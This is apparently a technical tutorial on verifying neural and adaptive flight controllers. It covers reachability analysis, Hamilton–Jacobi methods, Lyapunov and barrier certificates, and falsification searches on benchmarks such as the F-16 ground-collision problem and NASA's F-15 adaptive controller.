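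The shape a tool uses to store the set of states causes a second kind of error, called the wrapping effect. Suppose the state has two components and the dynamics rotate it by 10 degrees per step, roughly as happens to angle of attack and pitch rate during a pitch oscillation. A square of starting states stays the same size as it rotates. But a tool that stores only upright boxes must enclose each rotated box in a new upright one, which is 16 per cent wider. After 36 steps the true square is back where it started, while the box is about 200 times too wide.

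### Zonotopes and Taylor models

A zonotope avoids this error. It is a centre plus a sum of line segments, and a linear map transforms the centre and each segment, so rotating a zonotope loses no accuracy. Tools add segments to cover the errors from approximating nonlinear dynamics and neurons, and must occasionally merge segments to keep the number manageable.

A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. Because the polynomial retains the starting state, terms from different parts of the loop can cancel, but the remainders cannot, and multiplication enlarges them. If $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, squaring the model $x + [-0.1, 0.1]$ gives $x^2 + [-0.21, 0.21]$, which more than doubles the remainder.

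### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The α,β-CROWN verifier applies linear relaxation to whole networks. It starts from the output and substitutes the straight-line bounds layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. One such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. If the bound is too loose, the tool splits the input region and bounds each piece separately, a method called branch and bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The tool usually searches for a counterexample by gradient descent before computing any bounds, since a single violation disproves the property.

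Splitting takes much more computation as the number of states grows. Dividing each of three states into ten parts makes 1,000 pieces, but doing the same for six states makes a million. Tools therefore have to choose which state to split, and they commonly choose the one whose range, multiplied by its coefficient in the linear bound, is largest.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, extended the method from a network alone to a network and plant together. Their verifier, CLIPPER, combines all the time steps into one function, with linear bounds on both the plant's nonlinear terms and the neurons. It can split the state at an intermediate time as well as at the start. On two benchmarks, with 96 pieces allowed in each case, this gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting the starting set alone, but took 15 to 25 per cent more computing time.

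In every run on the standard benchmarks, CLIPPER's selection rule refined the plant's bounds and never split a neuron. On a simple car model, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons could be either on or off within the initial sets. For controllers of this size, then, most of the error came from the dynamics, and a better network verifier alone would have helped little.

Networks that process images are harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues also studied a car that brakes using a simulated camera. Earlier work had divided the car's distances and speeds into 10,000 cells but had not determined whether 3,868 of them were safe. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, and the image experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

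### Mixed-integer encodings and backward reachability

A mixed-integer program can represent a ReLU unit exactly. For an input $v$ between $-1$ and $1$ and output $w$, it uses a switch $z$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$w \ge 0, \qquad w \ge v, \qquad w \le z, \qquad w \le v + 1 - z.$$

If $z = 0$, these conditions give $w = 0$, and if $z = 1$, they give $w = v$. On the two-neuron example, a solver would find the exact set. But every neuron that could be on or off needs its own binary variable, and in the worst case each one doubles the solver's work. The encoding also does not cover sigmoid and tanh networks, because their activation functions are not piecewise linear.

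Solvers of this kind can also work backwards, from a set of final states to the states that lead there. With disturbances, they must distinguish states that must reach the final set from states that only may reach it. Suppose the example has a disturbance $d$ between $-0.05$ and $0.05$, so that $x^+ = 0.2x + d$, and the goal is $|x| \le 0.1$. Every start with $|x| \le 0.25$ must reach the goal in one step, whatever the disturbance, while starts with $|x|$ up to 0.75 may reach it for some disturbances. An engineer proving that an aircraft reaches a goal needs the "must" set and should underestimate it rather than overestimate it. Proving that the aircraft avoids danger requires the "may" set for the dangerous states, which should be overestimated instead.

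A verifier can then combine forward and backward analysis. One forward step from $|x| \le 1$ gives $|x| \le 0.25$, the same set that backward analysis shows must reach the goal at the next step. So every starting state reaches the goal in two steps, though each calculation covers only one.

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) used this idea with at least three quarters of the steps done forwards. The times below, in seconds, are for their smallest and largest controllers, which had half and twice as many neurons as the corresponding competition benchmarks.

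| Problem | Forward only | Combined, to prove the goal | Combined, to prove avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating actuator, 4 states, 20 steps | 2.0 to 3.3 | 11 to 17 | 6.4 to 8.9 |
| Car, 4 states, 50 steps | 1,303 to 2,928 | 281 to 385 | 292 to 409 |
| Rigid-body attitude, 6 states, 10 steps | 6,980 to 7,223 | 8,365 to 10,659 | 4,001 to 4,182 |

Forward analysis checks both properties in one run, but the combined method needs a separate run for each, so it clearly saved time overall only on the car problem. For attitude control, the closest of the three problems to flight, proving both properties took longer with the combined method than with forward analysis alone.

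### Results on aircraft benchmarks

ARCH is an annual friendly competition for verification tools, with a category for neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) published the latest edition's results in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* in July. In September, Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER and five other tools on the 2025 benchmarks, all on one desktop workstation. CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 problems and CORA, which is based on zonotopes, handled eight. The four aerospace problems gave these results:

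| Problem | States | Controller | Simulated time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 sigmoid units | 3 s | Proved by CROWN-Reach in 2.4 s, CLIPPER in 3.5 s and immrax in 20 s |
| Airplane | 12 | ReLU layers of 100, 100 and 20 units | 2 s | Requirement is false; CLIPPER computed the sets in 14.6 s and immrax in 61.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 sigmoid units | 5 s | No tool succeeded |
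| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 tanh units | 40 s | No tool succeeded |

The attitude result is a proof, and it was quick to compute. In the airplane benchmark, sampled flights violate the requirement, so the result shows only that two tools can compute reachable sets for a 12-state model. The model is also much simpler than an airliner. Its mass, moments of inertia and gravity all equal 1, and the network commands three forces and three moments directly, without control surfaces.

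The docking problem has only four states and linear dynamics, so the number of states does not explain every failure. Its starting region is 36 metres wide in each direction, and its network is larger than most of the others. CORA was also faster than CLIPPER on the car and on two robot-navigation problems, in one case taking 7.4 seconds compared with CLIPPER's 105.5. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the wrapping effect, since these vehicles turn and CLIPPER stores its sets as boxes aligned with the coordinate axes.

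All these results concern models that advance in discrete steps by Euler's method, in which the state changes by its current rate times the step length. This approximation can change the behaviour considerably. With steps of 0.1 seconds, an undamped oscillation at 3 radians per second, which should keep a constant amplitude, grows to 3.6 times its original amplitude in three seconds. The competition specifies the problems in continuous time, and a tool that succeeds in one setting may not succeed in the other.

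### Hamilton–Jacobi methods

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis assigns every state a value instead of storing boxes or polynomials. This value is the smallest safety margin the aircraft will have before the time limit under worst-case disturbances and sensor errors. States with a value of zero or less are unsafe.

Let $l(x)$ be the margin at state $x$, for example the distance to the edge of a runway. At the final time the value $V$ equals $l$. A solver then works backwards in time on a grid of states using

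$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_{d,e} \nabla V\cdot f(x,d,e),\; l(x) - V\right\} = 0,$$

where $f$ is the closed loop, $d$ the disturbance and $e$ the error in the estimated state. The inner minimum picks the disturbance and error that reduce the value fastest. The term $l - V$ ensures that a later recovery cannot erase an earlier violation.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the method to an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, a problem closely related to the TaxiNet runway system. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula sets the steering from those estimates. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. Computing a solution on a grid with 101 points for each of the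 three states took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

The analysis replaced the camera network with the true state plus any error within a bound, based on the network's measured errors on simulated runway images. The aircraft's starting state was safe for bounds that covered up to 99.68 per cent of those errors. At that coverage, if the controller used one image a second and the errors were independent, about 6 per cent of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the bounds. The proof would not apply to those runs, though the aircraft might still stay on the runway. At 99.7 per cent coverage the original steering gains failed, but the same analysis identified other gains that passed.

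They also compared the grid method with NNV, a tool that propagates sets, on a second example, a rover with a neural controller. NNV's unsafe regions had 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of the grid method's, and the ratio grew with the time horizon. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor. In a test with a different controller, 10,000 random simulations from each grid state still missed many unsafe states, because random errors rarely combine to produce the worst case.

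The main weakness of a grid is that its size grows exponentially with the number of states. With 101 points per state, three states need about a million grid points, but 12 would need more than $10^{24}$. The values between grid points are also numerical estimates. On the taxiing grid, neighbouring points were 22 centimetres apart across the runway, so I would not trust the computed boundary to much better than 22 centimetres without a separate bound on the numerical error.

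### Learned Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Most of these results cover a few seconds of motion, but a reachable set can sometimes prove a guarantee for all time. In the two-neuron example, the set after one step lies inside the starting set, so all later sets do too. For an aircraft, the set can take many steps to return inside the starting set, and the over-approximation may grow too large before it does.

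A Lyapunov function gives an unlimited guarantee from a check of one step. The earlier methods restricted it to a polynomial or a quadratic form. A neural network can represent many more shapes, and its training does not need to be trustworthy, because a verifier checks the finished network. Let $x^+ = g(x)$ be the closed loop and $V$ the certificate network, with $V$ zero at trim and positive elsewhere. Li, Zhong and colleagues check that every state $x$ in a chosen box satisfies at least one of two conditions:

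- $V(x) \ge \rho$, which means that the state lies outside the claimed region.
- $V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)$, and $g(x)$ is still in the box.

Here $\rho$ sets the size of the region, and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the rate at which $V$ decreases. If the check succeeds, the system returns to trim from every state in the box with $V(x) < \rho$. For the two-neuron controller, the network $V(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ works. It equals $|x|$, and the closed loop reduces it by 80 per cent at each step. With the box from $-1$ to $1$, $\rho = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a verifier can confirm the conditions by splitting the box at zero.

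Near trim, $V$ and its decrease both approach zero, and a verifier cannot prove a strict inequality with no margin. One of the tutorial's examples therefore sets $\kappa = 0.1$ and lets $V$ exceed its required value by up to $10^{-6}$. This proves only that $V$ eventually falls to about $10^{-5}$. That would normally be good enough for flight, provided an engineer works out how large a motion this value of $V$ allows.

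A barrier certificate proves that the system never leaves a safe region, whether or not it returns to trim. It is a function $h$ that is positive inside the region and zero on its boundary, with

$$\nabla h\cdot f(x) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

throughout the region for some positive $\alpha$. Then $h$ can shrink no faster than $e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never becomes negative. The obvious choice for the taxiing aircraft, the distance to the runway edge, fails this test because an aircraft near the edge may be pointing outwards. A working barrier must combine position and heading. With more states such a function becomes hard to guess, which is a good reason to train one.

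Training usually alternates with checking. The verifier or a search finds a state that breaks the conditions, and the training program adds that state to the data and adjusts the controller and certificate. Another approach trains the network to improve the verifier's bounds directly, which works because the bounds vary smoothly enough with the network's weights for gradient-based training. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that, in a planar quadrotor example, this approach produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

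To give an unlimited guarantee, the verifier must cover the whole region, including states far from any normal flight, whereas a reachable set only has to cover motions from the chosen start.

### When the controller learns in flight

All the analyses above assume fixed weights. If an adaptive law changes the weights, they become part of the state, as they did in the Lyapunov proofs. A controller with 20 adaptive weights for the three rotation rates has at least 23 states, nearly twice as many as the quadrotor that every tool in the comparison failed on.

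Enclosing the reachable states in a box adds a difficulty beyond the number of states. The scalar regulator from earlier, $\dot x = (2-k)x$ and $\dot k = 10x^2$, shows this when $k = 0$ at the start and $x$ is anywhere between $-1$ and $1$. The solution from $x = 1$ peaks at $x = 1.18$, with the gain at 2, while a start at $x = 0$ leaves the gain at zero. A box around all the states at that moment therefore also contains $x = 1.18$ with $k = 0$, a combination that never occurs. From that combination $x$ would peak at 1.34, and boxing the states again at that peak allows 1.48. The bound keeps rising with each new box, although the real system is stable. The proof of stability depends on large disturbances having already raised the gain, and a box discards this relation between $x$ and $k$.

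In *Approximate Verification of a Class of Adaptive Control Systems* (2004), Prasanth, Chen and colleagues proposed a method that can retain such relations. They considered a linear aircraft model whose coefficients are unknown, together with an observer and an adaptive law that estimates the coefficients. If the aircraft model has $n$ states, the closed loop adds $n$ for the observer's error and $n^2$ for the coefficient errors. A model of the three rotation rates therefore gives 15 states in total, and a model with six states gives 48. The equations are polynomial, which the method requires.

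Their idea is to find a polynomial $v$ of the full state that can rise only as fast as disturbances and commands supply energy. If $w$ collects these inputs, the condition is

$$w^{\mathsf T}w - \nabla v\cdot f(x,w) \ge 0.$$

Suppose a function $v$ of the state satisfies $\dot v \le w^{\mathsf T}w$ along every trajectory. If the total energy of the input $w$, the integral of $w^{\mathsf T}w$, is at most 1, then $v$ can never exceed its starting value by more than 1. The states that satisfy this bound over-approximate the reachable set. For example, let $\dot x = -x + w$ start from zero, and let $v = 2x^2$. Then $w^2 - \dot v = (w - 2x)^2$, which is never negative, so $v$ is at most 1 and $|x|$ can never exceed $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, which is the smallest correct limit.

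Prasanth and colleagues used a theorem by Handelman to find $v$ by computer. Any polynomial that is positive throughout a box can be written as a sum of products of the functions that define the box's sides, with no negative coefficients. For example, on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, $2 - x - x^2$ equals $(1-x) + (1-x)(1+x)$. Searching for the coefficients is a linear program, which computers can solve reliably even at large sizes. The method is meant to bound the transient, such as the largest tracking error or command.

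The paper gives no numerical example and names the size of the linear programs as a main obstacle. It reports finding no useful limit on how many products a proof might need. With 15 states, three commands and three disturbances, there are 163,185 products of up to four side functions and more than 12 million of up to six. The printed closed-loop equations also need correcting before use. The coefficient error enters the aircraft's equation with the wrong sign, and the adaptive law has an extra damping term that a flight computer could not calculate, because the term contains the unknown coefficients.

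In a more recent, closely related calculation, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026, *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*) analysed controllers that choose their commands by running a few steps of gradient descent in each control cycle. They treated the planned commands as extra states and tracked them together with the system's own states using Taylor models. When the remainders grew too large, the program converted them into new variables, so that later errors could still cancel.

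| | Planar quadrotor | Cart with a pole |
|---|---|---|
| Physical states | 6 | 4 |
| Planned commands | 8 | 6 |
| Gradient steps in 5 s of motion | 250 | 400 |
| Width of the starting set in position | 0.02 mm | 0.1 mm |
| Computing time on one processor core | 71 minutes | 5.4 hours |

The starting sets are tiny, and these controllers are easier to analyse in one important respect than adaptive ones, which must keep what they have learned. These controllers reset the planned commands to zero at every control cycle, so errors in those variables do not carry over. Le and colleagues chose this reset partly to make verification easier.

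The analysis must also cover a whole flight. In the earlier example of parameter drift, the loop became unstable after about 6,400 seconds. At ten steps per second, that is about 64,000 steps, whereas the attitude benchmark covers 30. The analysis could not stop early by finding a reachable set that lies inside an earlier one, because the gain in that example only rises. Treating a projected gain as an arbitrary disturbance within its limits would remove the extra dimensions, but every gain within those limits would then have to stabilise the aircraft, as with the sector test.

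## Searching simulations for violations of flight control requirements

In the comparison of reachability tools, none could handle a 12-state quadrotor with a fixed network, and a learning controller has even more states. Simulating a single flight of either system is easy, and falsification takes advantage of this. An optimiser proposes flight conditions, a simulator runs the flight, and a score computed from the result guides the next proposal, until a flight violates a requirement. The optimiser doesn't need equations, so the method also works on compiled flight code. As in the search for diverging F/A-18 flights, the method can show that a controller violates a requirement, but not that it always meets one.

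### From a sentence to a formula

Take the requirement that within 3 seconds of a command the pitch error falls below 0.5 degrees and stays there for 5 seconds. Engineers usually write such requirements in signal temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator $\Box_{[a,b]}$ means "always, from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now", and $\Diamond_{[a,b]}$ means "eventually", at some moment in that interval. If $e$ is the pitch error in degrees, the requirement after one command is

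$$\Diamond_{[0,3]}\,\Box_{[0,5]}\,(|e|<0.5).$$

The error must stay below 0.5 degrees for 5 seconds, starting at some moment in the first 3 seconds. Reversing the operators to $\Box_{[0,5]}\Diamond_{[0,3]}$ would only require the error to dip below 0.5 degrees at least once in every 3-second window that starts in the first 5 seconds, and an aircraft that oscillates continually could meet that requirement.

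For a flight with many commands, let $c$ be true at each instant when the pilot gives a new one. The requirement becomes

$$\Box_{[0,T]}\bigl(c \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,3]}\,\Box_{[0,5]}\,(|e|<0.5)\bigr).$$

With this version, if the pilot gives a second command 2 seconds after the first, the error jumps and the aircraft will probably fail the requirement for the first command, even with a perfect controller. This problem is easy to miss in the English sentence. The engineer has to rule out such cases, for instance by keeping commands at least 8 seconds apart.

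### Robustness values

A robustness value replaces "true" or "false" with a number. It is positive if the flight satisfies the formula and negative if the flight violates it, and its size is the margin. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the standard rules. The robustness value of $|e|<0.5$ at one instant is $0.5-|e|$. "Always" takes the minimum over its interval and "eventually" takes the maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes the sign.

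The table applies these rules to a flight with one sample per second.

| Seconds after the command | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the pitch error, degrees | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Margin, $0.5-\lvert e\rvert$ | −3.5 | −1.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lowest margin from now to 5 s later | −3.5 | −1.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | | | | | |

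"Eventually" takes the largest number in the last row, so the robustness value is 0.1. The flight therefore meets the requirement by 0.1 degrees.

Suppose a gust adds 0.05 degrees to the error at 5 seconds for each metre per second of gust speed. A gust of 1 metre per second lowers the robustness value to 0.05, and an optimiser can use this drop to direct its search towards stronger gusts. At 3 metres per second the value is −0.05, which is a violation. A pass-or-fail test would give the same result for no gust and for the weak gust, so the optimiser could not use it to choose a search direction.

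The robustness value depends only on the sample at 5 seconds, so raising the error at 1 second from 1.8 to 3 degrees does not change it. Robustness is therefore often flat, with sudden bends where a different sample becomes critical, and ordinary gradient methods work poorly on it.

Sampling once a second could also miss a brief excursion. The ARCH competition, whose results for neural controllers appeared earlier, has a separate falsification category with benchmarks sampled every 0.01 seconds. One tool in that category, FalCAuN, samples less often and ignores some of the behaviour between samples. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* that some of the violations it found disappeared when the organisers checked them.

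### Describing the inputs

A stick movement can have infinitely many shapes. Falsification tools reduce it to a few values at set times, called control points, and interpolate between them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. They use seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, so the search is over ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6, which is 0.4 below the limit, so the robustness value is 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives a top speed of 120.2, which violates the requirement.

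The choice of control points can matter more than the optimiser. Another requirement for the same car is to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the 2026 competition results, purely random search found a violation of this requirement in one run out of ten, after 923 simulations, when participants could choose the form of the inputs. When the inputs had to be constant between jumps at fixed times, it found a violation in all ten runs, after about 21 simulations on average.

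A search that holds each stick input constant for 5 seconds cannot reproduce a pilot who reverses the stick every second, so no optimiser would find an oscillation that depends on those reversals. One control point per second on each of three axes would allow them, but a 30-second flight would then have 90 numbers to search over.

### Choosing an optimiser

Many tools fit a cheap approximation, called a surrogate, to the simulations run so far and search that instead. The method in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses a decision tree, which predicts robustness from a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. The steps are:

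1. Simulate a set of random inputs and compute their robustness values.
2. Fit the tree and find the leaves with negative predictions or, if there are none, the leaves closest to zero.
3. Trace each of these leaves back to the root. The answers along the way define a region of inputs.
4. Simulate random inputs from that region, and refit the tree if none of them violates the requirement.

The region is useful in itself, since an engineer can read it as a rough explanation of when the system fails.

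Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model as the optimiser. Its prompt contained the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, the last ten simulations, and the time in each simulation that determined its robustness value. For the car's speed limit, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano needed 25 simulations on average and failed in one run of ten when the prompt omitted the formula and numbered the inputs instead of naming them. With the names and the formula, it found a violation in every run and needed 1.4 simulations on average. The larger GPT-5 mini found a violation in the first simulation of all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each.

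GPT-5 mini never found a violation of the first-gear requirement in 100 simulations per run. Gears are whole numbers, so the robustness value stays at fixed levels such as 0.5, and knowing what a throttle does doesn't help when the value is flat. GPT-5 mini was also slow, taking about 82 seconds per proposal on the car.

### Mixing degrees and feet

Suppose that an aircraft must keep its pitch error below 0.5 degrees and its altitude error below 100 feet. The robustness value at each instant is

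$$\min(0.5-|e|,\; 100-|h|).$$

With a pitch error of 0.1 degrees and an altitude error of 20 feet, the value is the smaller of 0.4 and 80. If the altitude error grows to 95 feet, it is the smaller of 0.4 and 5. The scale problem is that the value is 0.4 both times, so the optimiser cannot detect that the aircraft has almost broken the altitude limit.

Dividing each margin by its limit reduces the altitude margin from 0.8 to 0.05, so it determines the result. But an engineer can't divide by a limit of zero, such as ground level, and has to supply a typical range instead. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) uses a range of 0 to 4,040 for the altitude of a simulated F-16.

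ForeSee, another tool in the competition, avoids comparing the two margins by computing a number for only one part of the formula and checking the other parts as true or false. In the example, it could reduce the altitude margin alone. A tree search tries measuring different parts, and a numerical optimiser runs for each choice.

### The F-16 benchmark

*Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) presents the standard aircraft problem for these tools. Its F-16 model has 16 states, 13 for the aircraft and engine and three for the controller. After a short delay, a simple automatic recovery rolls the wings level and then pulls up at 5 g until the nose is above the horizon. The aircraft must stay above the ground. Without a recovery, an aircraft starting at 3,600 feet, 72 degrees nose-down and at the model's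 default speed of 540 feet per second would hit the ground in about 7 seconds.

Real F-16s have an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which had saved seven lives by early 2018. Heidlauf and colleagues state that the recovery logic in their benchmark has no connection with that system's code. A violation in the benchmark is therefore not evidence of how the real system behaves.

In the competition version, the search varies only the initial roll, pitch and heading. Roll lies between 36 and 51 degrees, and the nose points 63 to 72 degrees below the horizon. Each tool gets ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations, and the averages leave out runs that found no violation.

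| Search on the F-16 benchmark | Runs with a violation | Average simulations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four tools in the 2026 competition | 10 of 10 each | About 46 to 389 |
| FReaK, 2025 competition | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini with names and formula | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5 nano with numbered inputs only | 10 of 10 | 3.3 |
| Part-X, both competitions | 0 of 10 | None found |

*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives FReaK an average of 1 simulation, which is hard to reconcile with the dozens or hundreds that the other tools needed. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, FReaK starts with a random simulation, so an average of 1 implies that the aircraft hit the ground in the first simulation every time. Violations would then have to be common, and the other tools should have found them in fewer attempts. Perhaps the teams used different versions of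 the model or different settings. The organisers' checking software did not support the F-16 in either year, so the organisers did not independently confirm any of these violations.

The language model's success is also less impressive than it looks. GPT-5 nano did nearly as well without being told what the inputs meant. A person would probably start with the steepest dive and the largest bank, and one competing team set its tool to favour those. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that random search found no violation on this benchmark, but according to the 2025 competition report, nobody had tried it.

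More importantly for flight control, the benchmark takes three fixed numbers as inputs and includes no pilot commands or learning. It is a reasonable first test of a tool, but it is a poor guide to how many simulations an adaptive controller would need.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, because a search for any failure will nearly always find one if it has enough freedom. A search that can use any gust, for example, will find one that no aircraft could survive. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA was developing ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS.

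The method scores each sequence of disturbances it tries. At each time step, it adds the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability to the score. At the end, it adds a bonus if the aircraft collided or subtracts the distance by which they missed each other. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest score goes to the most probable sequence that ends in a collision. For example, three disturbances with probability 0.1 each lower the score by a total of 6.9, while a single disturbance with probability 0.00001 lowers it by 11.5. If both sequences end in a collision, the first scores higher.

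Lee and colleagues could not read the internal state of the prototype, which was a compiled program, so they had the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising sequence and vary its continuation without needing that state. It built a tree of seeds and mostly extended the branches with the best scores.

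The search covered 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations for each. The aim was to find near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These occurred in 18 of the 100 encounters. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so an instruction to climb then sent the lower aircraft towards the other. Others involved a very fast turn, or a pilot who first moved against the instruction.

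The encounters came from a distribution chosen to make collisions likely, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate. The likelihoods also do not rank the failures reliably, because they are probability densities for encounters with different starting conditions and lengths. Lee and colleagues describe a case with a fast turn and a fast descent as operationally very unlikely, yet its density, $6.5\times10^{-17}$, is 12 times that of a more ordinary altitude crossing. The densities are more useful for choosing between two continuations of the same encounter.

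Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds, rewarding the search when ACAS X, the newer system, failed and TCAS did not. The same comparison would suit an adaptive control law that replaces a fixed one, because the search would concentrate on failures that adaptation introduces rather than on gusts that make both laws fail.

### A failure inside NASA's learning controller

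Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) report the most instructive search on an adaptive flight controller in *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*. They tested a 2001 research model from NASA's F-15 programme, in which learning networks correct the commands of a conventional controller. They planted no errors in the model and did not know whether it contained any.

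The study varied 11 gains: eight in the conventional controller and three learning gains. It divided the range of each into five bins. Trying every combination of bins would have taken nearly 49 million runs, so the study used 487, chosen so that every combination of bins for any three gains occurred at least once. Each run simulated 10 seconds in steps of 0.005 seconds. The pilot input was one doublet, a push one way and then the other, on all three axes at once.

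They had no requirements document, so they made up their own criteria:

- a roll rate above 200, a pitch rate above 110 or a yaw rate above 30 degrees per second
- a jump between time steps of more than 5 degrees in sideslip, 30 degrees in angle of attack or 1,000 feet in height
- any output that became infinite or "not a number", the computer's marker for an undefined result

The limits on jumps are extremely loose. A change of 1,000 feet in 0.005 seconds is 200,000 feet per second, so only a numerical breakdown could exceed that limit.

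Slightly more than half the runs failed, each with an output that became "not a number". A learning program then searched for combinations of up to four settings that made failure more likely. Only one setting mattered by itself, a roll gain of the conventional controller. When this gain was between 0.54 and 0.60, fewer than 10 per cent of runs succeeded. At other values, including the design value of 0.5, failures were about as common as successes. An engineer relying on this result alone might have lowered the roll gain without fixing the fault.

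Thompson and colleagues next tried a model checker, a tool that steps through a program's possible states. It ran out of memory on the first pass around the control loop, while the networks were learning. They then repeated the same 487 runs without the networks, and none produced an undefined result. This and the roll gain suggested that the problem was in the roll-axis network. They recorded that network's inputs and outputs during a simulation and found a step at which every input was an ordinary number but the output was not.

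The network's code alone was small enough for the model checker. Starting from the recorded inputs, the checker traced the failure to a value that the program passed to an exponential function without checking its size. In double-precision arithmetic, $e^{710}$ is already too large to represent and becomes infinite. The program probably divided one such infinity by another, which gives an undefined result. Limiting the value before the exponential removed the failures.

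A Lyapunov proof would not have found this error, because in exact mathematics the exponential of any number is finite. The controller could have been proved stable and still have sent an undefined command to the control surfaces. Random runs showed that something was wrong and the model checker showed where, but diagnosing the error also required the comparison run and the recorded signals.

A robustness-guided search could miss this type of failure if it computes "always" with MATLAB's minimum function, which skips undefined values by default. The search could then score only the part of the flight before the breakdown and report a pass.

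### Why learning controllers need long tests

Each run by Thompson and colleagues started with fresh network weights and ended after 10 seconds. These runs exposed an error that appeared as soon as the networks became active, but they could not have exposed a fault that builds up over a flight.

In the earlier example of parameter drift, with a constant disturbance of 0.1, the loop became unstable after about 6,400 seconds. The tracking error was about 0.038 after one minute, 0.018 after ten minutes and 0.008 after 100 minutes, shortly before the failure. A search that scores tracking error would therefore rate the most dangerous state as the safest. The drift formula predicts instability within a 10-second run only if the disturbance reaches about 2.5, which is 25 times the disturbance in the example.

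The input has to include the flight before the final manoeuvre, because the controller's weights depend on it. A search that varies only the final manoeuvre would begin that manoeuvre with the same weights every time. An input could, for example, start with a long, quiet cruise under a small steady disturbance and then introduce a sharp manoeuvre or a damaged control surface. The quiet cruise lets gains drift and leaves poorly excited parameters wrong, and the sudden change tests the controller in that condition.

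Two-hour flights take a lot of simulation time. A budget of 1,500 ten-second simulations amounts to about four hours of simulated flight, enough for only two such flights.

One way to save time is to add a requirement on the adaptive parameters, such as $\Box(k<10)$. In the drift example, the margin to this limit after one minute is 5.4 with a disturbance of 0.1 and 3.8 with 0.2. Short runs can therefore steer the optimiser towards stronger disturbances, even though the loop is still far from unstable. Another way is to include the starting weights in the search. With $k$ starting above 14.5, instability appears within seconds. But the search may then return weights that no flight could produce, so the engineer still needs to find a flight that leads to them.

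### When the search finds nothing

In the 2026 competition, no participating tool found a violation of the requirement for a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, even with up to 1,500 simulations per run. But FReaK, which did not take part that year, had found violations of the same requirement in all ten of its 2025 runs, after 45 simulations on average, and the organisers had confirmed them. The failure of several different tools to find a violation is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, particularly if they describe the inputs in similar ways.

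Ordinary statistics also cannot turn such a result into a failure rate, because an optimiser chooses each flight based on earlier ones. The flights are therefore not independent samples of normal operation, unlike those in a random simulation campaign.

One way to measure coverage is to count the combinations of settings tested. The 487 NASA runs covered every combination of three bins, but only about one in 100,000 of the full combinations, and all used the same pilot input. Part-X, the only tool to report probabilistic guarantees in 2025 and 2026, tries to estimate the fraction of all inputs that violate the requirement. It divides the input space into regions, fits a statistical model of robustness in each, and concentrates further simulations where the model is uncertain. It then uses these models to compute lower and upper limits on the violating fraction, with a stated confidence of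 95 per cent.

An upper limit on violations would be most valuable when a search finds none, as the 2025 competition report points out, but the published limits are not trustworthy. For the F-16, Part-X found no violation and gave an upper limit of zero, although the other tools reported violations in every run.

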